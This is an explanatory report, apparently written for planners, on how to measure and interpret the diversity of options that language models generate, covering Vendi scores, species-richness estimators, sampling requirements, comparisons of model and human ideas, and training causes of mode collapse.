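This definition treats all valid answers as equally good, but planners rarely think they are. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) builds a quality score for each item into the Vendi score, a diversity measure explained below. Quality scores for policy options would be matters of opinion, so it seems safer to report quality and variety separately. Planners should also apply the same pair check to every list.

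### Separating repetition within a session from repetition between sessions

Pooling the options from many sessions into one score would hide whether a model repeats one varied list, such as List B, or gives a narrow but different list each time, and these two problems need different remedies.

To test between-session diversity, Deng, Brucks and Toubia take only the first idea from each session and score those ideas as a set. No earlier idea in the session can have influenced the first one, so fixation cannot explain similarity among these first ideas. They draw ten sessions at random, score their first ideas, repeat this a hundred times and average the results. Planners with twenty sessions can do the same. They should also compare the complete lists, because a model might propose a wall first in every session but follow it with different options each time.

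To measure within-session diversity, Deng, Brucks and Toubia count how many distinct values a session has reached after each idea, then fit a straight line to those counts. A flatter slope means more fixation. List A's running count is 4, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, which gives a slope of 0.52. List B's, ignoring the two unworkable options, is 4, 8, 11, 12, 13, 14, 14, 15, 15, 15, which gives a slope of 1.06.

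The slope can mislead on a small grid because a list can soon run out of new values. A list that reached all 16 values by its fifth option would have a slope of 1.13, while a list that reached them steadily over ten options would have a higher slope of about 1.3, even though the first list is better. This matters less with their 28 categories, which take longer to run out. Planners with 16 values would do better to report how many values each list covers after five and ten options, which is 6 and 8 for List A and 13 and 15 for List B.

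Comparisons also need lists of equal length, since a longer list has more chances to reach a new value. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave five models design problems without fixing how many solutions to offer for each. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 10 and Grok 4.1 about 20. Comparing only the first ten from each would remove Grok's advantage, but it would also leave out any interesting solutions later in Grok's lists.

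### Measuring distance without a grid

Labelling options by hand takes time, and researchers with thousands of ideas usually turn to embeddings, the lists of numbers representing meaning that Srinivasan and colleagues used to compare people's answers. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

and one minus this number serves as the distance. A value of 1 means that the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, treated two product ideas as identical from 0.8 upwards. Two clothing repair kits scored 0.82, while a heated mug and a study lamp scored 0.36.

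These numbers depend on wording as well as meaning. Deng, Brucks and Toubia describe two people who suggested eating fruit every day, one in general terms and the other naming apples, oranges, bananas and cherries. The two suggestions had a similarity of only 0.37. Two ideas from a language model, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. A threshold of 0.8 would count the fruit suggestions as two ideas, and an average distance would make them look more varied than the equipment ideas.

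This matters most when comparing people with models, because people phrase the same thought in many ways while a model tends to keep one style. The size of the distortion depends on the measure. In the data of Deng, Brucks and Toubia, the standardised gap between people and GPT-4o was 2.4 to 3.3 times as large on one embedding measure as on their category measures. On another embedding measure, the percentage of distinct concepts left after grouping similar ideas, the gap was slightly smaller than on the category measures. Rewriting every option in one short format before computing the embeddings should help, provided it keeps the details that make an option different.

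Researchers most often average the distances over all pairs, which may be a poor choice. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on sets of 10,000 items. They varied the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them and how different the categories were, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. The average distance did fairly well on artificial data, but its correlation with the correct ranking fell by about half on sentences from Wikipedia. They advise against it and recommend graph entropy, followed by the Vendi score, when no single aspect of diversity matters most. The results also varied with the embedding model. Ten planning options are very different from 10,000 encyclopedia sentences, so the ranking is a reason to try several measures but doesn't prove that any one of them suits short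 lists.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from a table K of the similarities between every two items, with 1 for identical items and 0 for completely different ones. They divide the table by the number of items n and compute its eigenvalues λ_i, which show how much of the variation lies in each independent direction. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i).

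For the list with five copies each of two completely different plans, K/10 has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and eight of 0. The entropy is ln 2, so the score is 2, the number of different plans. Ten completely different options would score 10. As the number of equal groups goes from two to four to eight, the score rises from 2 to 4 to 8, while the average dissimilarity, counting each item's comparison with itself, rises only from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875.

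The Vendi score depends on how similarity is measured, so misleading embeddings will make it misleading too. Planners can avoid embeddings by measuring similarity as the share of dimensions on which two options match. The score also rises very little when a list includes a single unusual option. A list of nine identical walls and one completely different buy-out scores only 1.38, although the buy-out may be what makes the list worth reading. When the aim is to find one better option, a count of the distinct workable options is more useful.

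### Estimating what a model has yet to offer

Planners who run many sessions will see some options repeatedly and others only once. Ecologists face the same situation when they catch animals and want to know how many species they have missed. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably others that have not turned up at all.

The statistician Anne Chao turned this reasoning into a formula. If S is the number of distinct options so far, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice, the estimated total is

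S + f₁² / (2f₂).

Suppose twenty sessions give 200 options, and merging repeats leaves 30. Twelve of them appeared once and six appeared twice. The estimate is 30 + 144/12 = 42, so the model could probably produce about a dozen more. A related estimate, called Good-Turing, gives the chance that the next option is new as f₁ divided by the number of options drawn. Here it is 12/200, or 6%, so another session of ten options would add about 0.6 new ones on average.

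Poor merging can distort both estimates. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that unmerged paraphrases inflate the number of items seen once. If four of the twelve options seen once were rewordings of common ones, there would really be 26 distinct options, eight of them seen once, and the estimate would drop from 42 to 31. The formula can also underestimate the total. Żatuchin (2026), in *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, treats a version of it as a lower bound and notes that it adds nothing to the observed count when one item has appeared once and none twice, even though that single item suggests there may be others.

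The method has done well in a test where the answer was known. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked models to name mathematical theorems thousands of times and merged different names for the same theorem. They hid part of the answers and used a smoother formula related to Chao's to predict how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions closely matched the actual counts. However, a program can look up theorems by name, which it can't do with options for a flood plan.

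Even a perfect estimate would describe only what the model tends to produce under one prompt. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions and requests for longer lists raised both the observed and estimated totals. Meincke and colleagues estimated about 3,700 distinct product ideas for one prompt and 4,700 for another, using the same language model, and warn that such figures do not measure the whole idea space. If the flood prompt mentions "works", the model may never suggest moving homes, and the estimate of 42 will then exclude that option however many sessions the planners run. The curve of new ideas can therefore flatten while there are still options the model has not suggested. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), for example, reports only 200 non-duplicates among 4,000 generated ideas.

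To find out what the model misses, planners need to compare its options with a source it did not write, such as the grid or a pool of options from residents, engineers and other cities. They can count how many of the outside options appear in the model's sessions, or use embeddings to measure the distance from each outside option to the nearest one from the model. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compares model and human product ideas in this way. Coverage kept improving as the number of model ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, but some areas that people had explored remained hard for the model to reach. The outside pool also has gaps, so a list that matched all of it could still be incomplete.

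### How many sessions and prompts to use

The number of sessions depends on how rare an option planners are willing to miss. If an option appears in a share p of sessions, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

That means 14 sessions for an option that appears in 20% of them, 29 for one that appears in 10%, and 59 for one that appears in 5%.

Żatuchin provides some evidence on how quickly new answers run out. The study put 50 buying questions, such as which customer-management software is best for small businesses, to six models in 15 fresh sessions each and counted the organisations they named. To avoid depending on the order of the sessions, it calculated how many organisations an average group of k sessions would contain:

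A(k) = Σ_j [1 − C(n − f_j, k) / C(n, k)].

Here n is the number of sessions, f_j is the number in which organisation j was named, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k sessions from n. An organisation named in one of 15 sessions has a 67% chance of appearing in a random sample of ten of those sessions, and one named in two has a 90% chance.

For a typical question, one session produced 62% to 77% of the organisations that five sessions produced, depending on the model, and ten produced 93% to 95% of those from 15. A less selective way of recognising names lowered the second range to 89.5% to 94.7%. Even with 15 sessions, most questions had at least one organisation that appeared in only one of them. Żatuchin, who runs a company that sells such audits, concludes that the data don't support a universal rule for when to stop. Duplicate planning options are harder to merge than duplicate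 company names, so planners have less reason to assume that a list is nearly complete when the curve looks flat.

Repeating one prompt does not show how much its wording matters. Carichon and colleagues used 25 prompts for each problem and ran each three times, and found that both the problem description and the prompt changed the scores. Meincke and colleagues ran each of their main prompts at least ten times. For an important decision, a reasonable compromise is to run four wordings in ten fresh sessions each. If an option has a 10% chance of appearing in any one session, forty sessions give a 98% chance of seeing it at least once. If it has a 5% chance, they give an 87% chance.

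The four wordings should contain the same facts and limits. "How could the city reduce flood damage?" and "What could the city do so that floods harm fewer people and buildings?" are fair paraphrases, but adding that the council prefers walls changes the question. Planners should score each wording separately before pooling the results. If the options from two wordings differ more than the options from two random halves of one wording's sessions, the wording is affecting the options and planners need more wordings. They should also record the model's version and the date, and repeat the check after an update.

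## What experiments show about the options models offer

Researchers have compared ideas from people and language models mostly on products, metaphors and similar tasks, where many answers are acceptable and nobody needs special knowledge. A flood plan has legal and physical limits that a product like a fitness gadget doesn't have. The experiments can therefore show how a model's answers repeat, but a city can't use them to estimate how many of its options a model would miss.

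### Inside one session

The comparison by Deng, Brucks and Toubia is the most useful for planners because it measures variety within sessions and between sessions separately. They recruited 121 people online and asked each for ten fitness product ideas, one at a time. They kept the 99 who spent no more than 10% of the session on other screens, since the others might have looked up ideas or asked a chatbot. They then ran 99 sessions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, with matching instructions. The model also gave one idea at a time, and its earlier ideas stayed in its context.

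The 28 categories cover fitness goals, psychological needs and product forms, and make 810 possible combinations. A portable dumbbell set for holidays, for example, counts as strength training, convenience and traditional equipment.

Within a session, each further idea added an average of 1.020 new categories for people and 1.023 for GPT-4o, a difference well within chance (p = 0.90). An idea can add up to three new categories, so both repeatedly reused earlier ones. By the tenth idea, a typical person and a typical GPT-4o session had each covered about 12 of the 28 categories.

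One list from GPT-4o is therefore about as varied as one list from a person, so a manager who compares the two will see nothing wrong. But matching one person is a modest standard, given how much Gettys's students left out when they worked alone, and some models fall short of it. When Deng, Brucks and Toubia repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it added 0.895 categories per idea, significantly fewer than people did. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol added 0.992.

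Two older OpenAI models differed in how they moved from one option to the next. *Different Trajectories through Option Space in Humans and LLMs* (Dracheva and Phillips, 2024) compared their sequences of options with people's. According to its abstract, GPT-3 often went back to clusters of similar options it had already visited, while people moved on more steadily. GPT-4 went back less often than people did and left each cluster sooner. Both models are now out of date, but the contrast between them is a reason not to assume that a pattern found in one model will hold in the next.

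Studies of people working with a model are harder to interpret. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, asked ten novice designers to design office chairs with GPT-4o and the image generator Midjourney. They concluded that the models themselves showed fixation, but the designers wrote the prompts and chose which designs to submit, so some of the sameness may have come from them.

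### Between sessions of the same model

Ideas from separate sessions of one model overlap far more than ideas from separate people. In the fitness experiment, 99 people produced 990 ideas that fell into 208 combinations of categories, while GPT-4o's 990 ideas fell into 89.

| | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New categories per idea within a session (at most 3) | 1.020 | 1.023 | 0.895 | 0.992 |
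| Categories covered by ten first ideas (of 28) | 14.29 | 8.71 | 9.14 | 4.22 |
| Categories covered by all ideas (of 28) | 28 | 23 | 18 | 19 |
| Combinations covered by all ideas (of 810) | 208 | 89 | 63 | 68 |

The second row gives averages for random groups of ten. Ten identical ideas would cover three categories, one for each dimension, so a score of 4.22 means most sessions of GPT-5.6 Sol opened with much the same kind of product.

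GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached similar totals in different ways. Gemini's sessions started further apart but explored less as they went on, while GPT-5.6 Sol's started close together and then explored almost as widely as people did.

The gap between people and GPT-4o also grows with the number of lists. Ten people, with 100 ideas between them, produced about 59 different combinations on average, roughly 1.5 times the 40 or so from ten GPT-4o sessions. With 99 people and 99 sessions, the ratio was 2.3, because additional people kept adding new combinations while additional sessions mostly repeated earlier ones.

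The gap between people and GPT-4o remained when a different model labelled the ideas and when GPT-4o ran at a higher temperature. GPT-4o labelled the ideas in the main analysis. When Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled them instead, the totals were 224 combinations for people and 90 for GPT-4o. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 took GPT-4o from 89 combinations to 97, and at 2 much of the output was garbled.

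These counts use category labels, so people's lead doesn't depend on embeddings, which can exaggerate it. Embeddings can also rank models differently from these counts. Gemini's ideas were more varied than GPT-4o's when similar ideas were grouped into concepts (56.1% distinct against 47.8%), but less varied by the count of combinations.

The experiment covers one kind of product, and its participants were online volunteers rather than planners. Results from other tasks are similar, though most have weaker comparisons. Carichon and colleagues also found that models kept returning to familiar solutions to design problems. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked several leading models to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs, but in ten attempts the models gave only Euclid's. When asked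 100 times to write about a famous physicist, the models named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein.

The word "famous" favors well-known names, and many people would probably pick Einstein too. The request for a proof has no such cue, but ten attempts is a small sample. If a model gave some other proof in a quarter of its answers, ten attempts would still produce only Euclid's proof 6% of the time. The test shows that other proofs are uncommon in the models' answers, but not that the models never give them.

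*Do Large Language Models Produce Diverse Design Concepts?*, an older study by Ma, Grandi and colleagues, compared 4,000 designs from GPT-4 with 500 that online workers had written in 2019, before they could have used a chatbot. People's designs were more diverse on all five tasks, which included a milk frother and a machine for folding towels. In the basic procedure, however, GPT-4 produced all 50 designs for a task in one conversation, five at a time, with the earlier designs still in its context, while the human designs came from many people. The study therefore did not separate the two kinds of diversity, and GPT-4's lower score could reflect fixation within that conversation, a narrow starting point that other sessions would share, or both.

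### Whether newer models offer a wider range

Deng, Brucks and Toubia suggest that ideas from different sessions are becoming more alike as models advance, based on how similar GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas were. The evidence in their table is mixed, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's first ideas were slightly more varied than those of the older GPT-4o.

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison, found the opposite trend. It tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. The models answered 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, including historical events and important figures from 12 countries. Software split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million factual claims and merged those that meant the same. The score was the effective number of distinct claims, calculated from entropy in the same way as the effective number of options in List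 A.

A sample of a given size captures less of a varied source than of a repetitive one, so it can make the varied source look narrower than it is. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how complete each model's sample was and reduced the samples to the same level of completeness. After this adjustment, the range of claims had grown over the three years in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen. Models given web pages covered a wider range than models that relied on their training alone, and smaller models covered a wider range than larger ones.

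Even so, every model covered less than the first 40 pages of Google results did. The search sample was less complete than the models' samples, so the true gap is wider than the measured one. But those pages had many authors, which gives them the advantage a group of people has over one model.

Both trends may be real, because the two studies measured different things. A newer model may state more facts about river floods than an older one and still suggest a wall first in every session. The fitness experiment is closer to the task of drawing up options, but it covers only three models, which is too few to establish a trend.

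### Between different models

Asking several models may not widen a planner's list much, because different models can give similar answers. The best-known evidence for this is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The study took 100 open-ended questions from people's real conversations with chatbots and put each question 50 times to each of more than 70 models, 25 of which it reports in detail. It then used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were.

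When a model answered the same question 50 times, its answers were usually similar. Their average similarity was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and question. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of a range of iPhone cases shared several phrases word for word. Two models gave an identical motto for a self-help page, but both belong to the Qwen family, so that match is weaker evidence that different companies' models are converging.

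How alarming these numbers are depends on how similar we would expect the answers to be anyway. Random pairs of answers to different questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues note that this range only illustrates the scale and isn't a matched baseline. Answers to the same question score higher partly because they share a topic, a format and usually a tone.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer baseline in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers from 43 of the original models. They grouped the answers to each question by idea, once with a clustering program and once with a language model that read the text. Answers expressing different ideas typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Two models could therefore average 0.71, the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues report, when their answers share a topic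 and a style but not an idea.

Some similarity remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues report that 61.2% of response pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Among the pairs that Schaeffer and colleagues had classified as different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The models repeated themselves two to three times as often as a shared question alone would explain, a far smaller difference than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

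The two teams also disagree about the most quoted example, metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for one, plotted the answers in two dimensions, and saw two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues labelled what time was compared to in 2,150 answers from the 43 models. A river appeared in 90.2% of them, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in only 3.3%. The answers contained 144 different comparisons, or 78 without one model that gave long lists of metaphors.

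These labels make the models look more alike than two groups would, because nearly all the answers included the same image. But they also show that the models can produce many other images, though they rarely do. If the flood plan's conditional contracts to buy homes appear in one list in fifty, a planner can find them by running more sessions or changing the prompt, but an option that no model ever produces has to come from another source.

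Time may also be an unusually narrow topic. It was among the least varied of the 12 that Schaeffer and colleagues tested on a newer set of 15 models. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of people might also favor that comparison. Neither team has usable human answers to the same questions. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few online but discarded them, suspecting that language models had written most of them. The fitness experiment has a human comparison, but it doesn't report how much the three models' ideas overlapped with one another.

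Models can be equally repetitive but repeat different things. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open-weight models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other words were common in only one model family. Each of Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in between 26% and 53% of its poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%.

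All the models could produce far more words than they regularly used. The most common 1% of content words made up between 46% and 62% of all content words in their poems, compared with 25% in a collection of published human poems. The comparison is rough because that collection has only 1,442 poems, all by skilled writers. Different words also don't always mean different ideas, since two models could propose the same reservoir in different terms. Still, the poems suggest that models from different families may leave out different things, which the average similarity between them wouldn't show.

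Because models are alike, their agreement gives a planner less evidence that an option is good. If three models all propose a flood wall, they may share a tendency to suggest flood walls rather than have reached the same conclusion independently. Agreement among three engineers who know the river and haven't consulted one another would be stronger support.

### When the prompt contains an example

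In all these experiments, the models answered without seeing a sample solution. A planner who pastes last year's plan into a chat gives the model an example, as Jansson and Smith gave their designers, but the evidence on whether models copy examples as those designers did is less direct.

*ChatGPT as an inventor* (2024) describes a team that used ChatGPT to design a dart launcher. When the team listed the machines it could use, ChatGPT often focused on the last one. The team solved this by writing only that it had access to a workshop. ChatGPT also kept to its first concept. When improvements in launch distance levelled off, it recommended further testing and refinement, including changes to the dart that broke the rules of the challenge. By the time the team got it to propose a new concept, there was little time left to build one. These observations come from one project with an early model,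 and the team didn't run the same prompts with the list in a different order.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), people saw an example design and then used an image generator to develop their own. Their prompts often borrowed words from the brief or themes from the example, and the images were conceptually similar to the example in 44% of cases. Many images also contained the features the researchers were tracking. But the example influenced the generator only through what people typed, so the experiment can't separate copying by the model from copying by the person.

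Ma and colleagues came closer to a controlled test. In one version of their prompt, they gave GPT-4 three randomly chosen human designs before asking for 50 more. However, they scored how diverse the results were and did not count how many features of the three designs reappeared. A model could copy one feature into every design and still vary everything else.

Planners can run a more direct test themselves. They could include last year's flood plan in the prompt in 20 sessions, leave it out in 20 others, and count how many lists in each set include each feature of the plan. If raising the embankment appears in 18 lists with the plan and 6 without it, the plan is probably making the model more likely to suggest that option. Both prompts should ask for new options, since copying is a sensible response to a request for an update. Adding an unsuitable feature to the old plan, as Jansson and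 Smith did with their pictures, would also help, because a model might propose a good feature on its merits.

### The quality of single options

Individual ideas can be good even when their range is narrow. Deng, Brucks and Toubia cite five earlier studies as evidence that models' ideas are comparable to people's in novelty and quality. If fifty sessions on the University of Oklahoma's parking shortage all proposed only better transit services, every list would contain the top-rated remedy, but the fifty lists together would contain only one remedy.

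Models can also do well when the question seems to allow only two answers. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked graduate students or people with graduate degrees to write two alternatives for each of 164 dilemmas between two conflicting courses of action. One alternative was a compromise that kept something important from both sides. The other was a reframing that changed the terms of the conflict, for instance by involving someone the original choice ignored. In a dispute over whether to demolish a riverside street for a flood channel, a compromise might be to demolish only the empty houses, while a reframing might be to ask farmers upstream to store the water.

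Researchers gave language models the same task and had evaluators compare the results in pairs, using 100 cases. The table shows how often each source's alternatives won against those of the other three.

| | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise, overall | 29.3% | 58.0% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| Compromise, feasibility | 33.3% | 49.8% | 57.3% | 59.5% |
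| Reframing, overall | 23.7% | 67.7% | 55.2% | 53.5% |
| Reframing, feasibility | 43.0% | 43.8% | 59.3% | 33.8% |

All three models beat people overall, but their lead was less consistent on whether an alternative could work in practice. GPT-5's reframings won the most comparisons overall but were hardly ahead of people's on feasibility, and Qwen's were behind. Evaluators judged written proposals of about 25 words, which nobody tried to carry out. Someone using a model this way to find a third option should therefore check separately whether the legal powers, money and time exist to carry out even a convincing proposal.

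Each model received separate prompts for a compromise and a reframing, so the experiment tests what models can do on request, but not whether they would notice unprompted that a dilemma had other ways out. Each model also wrote only one alternative of each kind per dilemma, so the results don't show whether repeated sessions would produce the same compromise every time.

Choi and colleagues also added the alternatives to the original choices and asked both people and models to pick one of the four. People picked an added alternative 60.4% of the time when other people had written it and 62.2% when GPT-5 had. Fifteen models picked one 41.0% of the time when people had written it and 82.0% when GPT-5 had. The alternatives written by people and by GPT-5 belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole difference. But planners who ask a model to rank a list that mixes its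 own options with residents' suggestions should have people rank the list too, without telling them who wrote each option.

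## Why models return to familiar options

Researchers have proposed causes for this repetition at every stage, from the model's training text to the effect of items it has already written on the next one it chooses. Several probably act together, and some have much better evidence than others.

### One distribution from many authors

Deng, Brucks and Toubia argue in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* that each person holds a different part of a population's knowledge, while pre-training a language model merges everyone's writing into a single distribution.

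Merging alone doesn't have to narrow the answers. Suppose 30% of people would suggest a car park first. A model that had learned this exactly would suggest a car park first in 30% of its sessions, so the first ideas from twenty sessions would vary about as much as those of twenty people picked at random. The model's first ideas become more alike only if the training text overrepresents the car park or later training makes the model suggest it more often.

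Training text probably overrepresents familiar options, because people write about options that others are already discussing, as the Oklahoma student newspaper did. Models also handle frequent material better than rare material. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper on using language models for business strategy, describes experiments from 2023 by McCoy and colleagues. Models recalled the birthdays of 99% of famous people but only about 23% of obscure people. They could apply a common cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, but failed with shifts of 2 or 8 places, although the rule is the same. Those models are old, so the exact figures no longer apply.

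The frequency of options in pre-training text explains which ones models favor, but not why models favor them so strongly. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to name a US state and compared the answers with how often each state appears in a large collection of pre-training text. The models named California and Texas far more often than the text would suggest, so something after pre-training must have strengthened the preference.

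### How a taste for the typical sharpens a model

In preference training, developers adjust a model to get higher ratings from raters while keeping it close to the original model. Zhang and colleagues propose that raters score familiar text higher just because it is familiar. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have encountered before and to trust text that is easy to read.

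To see what this would do, let p(y) be the probability that the base model gives to an answer y, and u(y) the answer's real usefulness. If raters add a bonus for likely text, the reward is

r(y) = u(y) + α ln p(y),

where α is the strength of the bias. Training looks for new probabilities q(y) that maximise

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln(q(y) / p(y)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the model has moved from the base model, and β sets the penalty for moving. At the maximum, r(y) − β ln(q(y) / p(y)) must be the same for every answer. Otherwise, shifting a little probability from an answer with a lower value to one with a higher value would raise the total. Solving for q gives

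q(y) ∝ p(y) exp(r(y) / β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Substituting the biased reward turns the bonus into an extra power of p:

q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ exp(u(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Without bias, γ is 1. Any positive bias makes it larger. When several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out, so the trained model simply raises the base probabilities to the power γ and rescales them to add up to 100%. Suppose three flood options are equally good:

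| | Base model | Power 2 | Power 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood walls | 50% | 66% | 87% |
| Upstream storage | 30% | 24% | 11% |
| Moving homes | 20% | 11% | 2% |

A planner who gets one option per session would need 14 sessions with the base model to have a 95% chance of seeing "moving homes" at least once. The planner would need 27 sessions at power 2 and 134 at power 4.

The bias can also make the model less likely to propose a better option. Moving homes has to be more useful than flood walls by γβ ln(50/20) to become equally likely. That advantage is 0.92β without bias, 1.83β at power 2 and 3.67β at power 4, so it grows in proportion to the power. An unusual option therefore needs to look much better to raters before the model proposes it as often as the usual one.

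Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, then checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. Using two base models to measure typicality, they estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07. A shift of two standard deviations towards the more typical answer raised its chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

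In four other collections, the preferred answer was also the more likely one between 54% and 62% of the time. These comparisons didn't hold correctness constant, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one collection, so they are weaker evidence of people's tastes.

The HelpSteer result is good evidence of a bias, but some of the apparent preference for familiar answers may be a reasonable preference for clarity. A correct answer can still be confusing or badly organised, and typical wording is often easier to follow. The test also doesn't measure how much the bias sharpens a model. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't be used directly in the expression for γ. The powers of 2 and 4 in the table are only illustrations.

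Another result in the same paper suggests that preference training isn't the main cause in every model. Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of Tulu, a 70-billion-parameter model, continue poems. The diversity score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after it had learned to imitate example answers, and 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the loss therefore occurred before preference training.

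### Following one family of models through training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, looked at these stages much more closely. They used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developer published the intermediate versions and the training data. From one base model with 7 billion parameters, the developer had trained three lines:

- Think learned to write out its reasoning before answering. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates examples, it studied about 2.3 million answers from just two other models.
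- Instruct learned to answer directly, from about 2.2 million examples with more varied sources.
- RL-Zero skipped the examples and the preference training. It went straight to reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training reinforces those that score well.

Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured the average distance in meaning between the answers. The table shows how many percentage points of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored.

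| | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 | none |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 | none |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Diversity left | 38% | 34% | 93% |

Average distance can be an unreliable measure, but the Vendi score, which estimates the number of different answers, also fell, from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models. The models still varied their wording. When Think wrote stories, its score for varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A planner could easily mistake five different descriptions of a flood wall for five options.

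Think and Instruct ended up about equally narrow, but they lost diversity at different stages of training. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training data. Think learned to imitate a narrow set of answers from two teachers, so preference training had little diversity left to remove. Instruct learned from broader sources and kept more of its diversity until preference training, which removed more from it than from Think.

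The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's developer started from the version of Think that had already lost 62%, not from the base model, and trained it further on the broader examples. The loss then fell by 24 points, to 38%. The broader data may explain this recovery, but so may the second round of training. Separating the two would require training the base model directly on Instruct's examples.

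It is still hard to attribute the loss of range to one cause. Think lost most of its range while learning to imitate answers. No raters were favouring typical text at that stage, but its two teachers may have passed on some narrowness from their own training. Instruct lost 23 points in preference training, but a GPT model had judged some of its preference pairs, so human taste may not be responsible for that loss either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can either increase or reduce variety. Depending on the model and the data, answers can start out less or more varied than the examples they should match, and fine-tuning can correct either problem.

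Another explanation is that reinforcement learning trains models to maximise the average reward, according to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If one plan earns 10 points and another earns 9.9, the average is highest when the model always proposes the first. The penalty for moving away from the base model counteracts this pressure but doesn't remove its cause.

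RL-Zero kept 93% of its diversity without such a penalty, which seems to contradict this account. But that figure is an average over 15 tasks, many of which had little to do with what training rewarded. The pressure is clearer on tasks that training rewarded directly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity from Instruct.

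The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems on a single try and Think solved 93%, so many of the answers that disappeared were wrong and not worth keeping. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone, less than 10% of the narrowing remained for one set of programming tasks, 57% to 64% for mathematics, and 83% for instructions with checkable requirements, such as a required format.

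Planning questions have no answer key, so they are more like the study's story-writing tasks and questions about contested values. On one set of value questions, the Think model lost 78% of its diversity. Nobody can tell how many of the missing answers were useful, because the method for separating errors from real alternatives needs a list of correct answers. But judges preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so a planner who went back to a base model would get much lower quality.

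Switching off Think's written reasoning restored the range on almost none of the tasks, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18 points. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made at the time of use can't fix the loss on their own. Their test supports a narrower conclusion, since they didn't try prompts that ask for several different answers. With one such prompt, the fully preference-trained Tulu model recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity in the poem test.

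### Why a higher temperature helps little

A planner who raises the temperature to make a model less repetitive will not exactly reverse the effect of preference training. Temperature evens out the probabilities of the next token (a word or part of a word), and the software applies it one token at a time. If training has raised the probabilities of whole answers to a power of 2, a temperature of 2 would cancel this exactly only if it were applied to whole answers.

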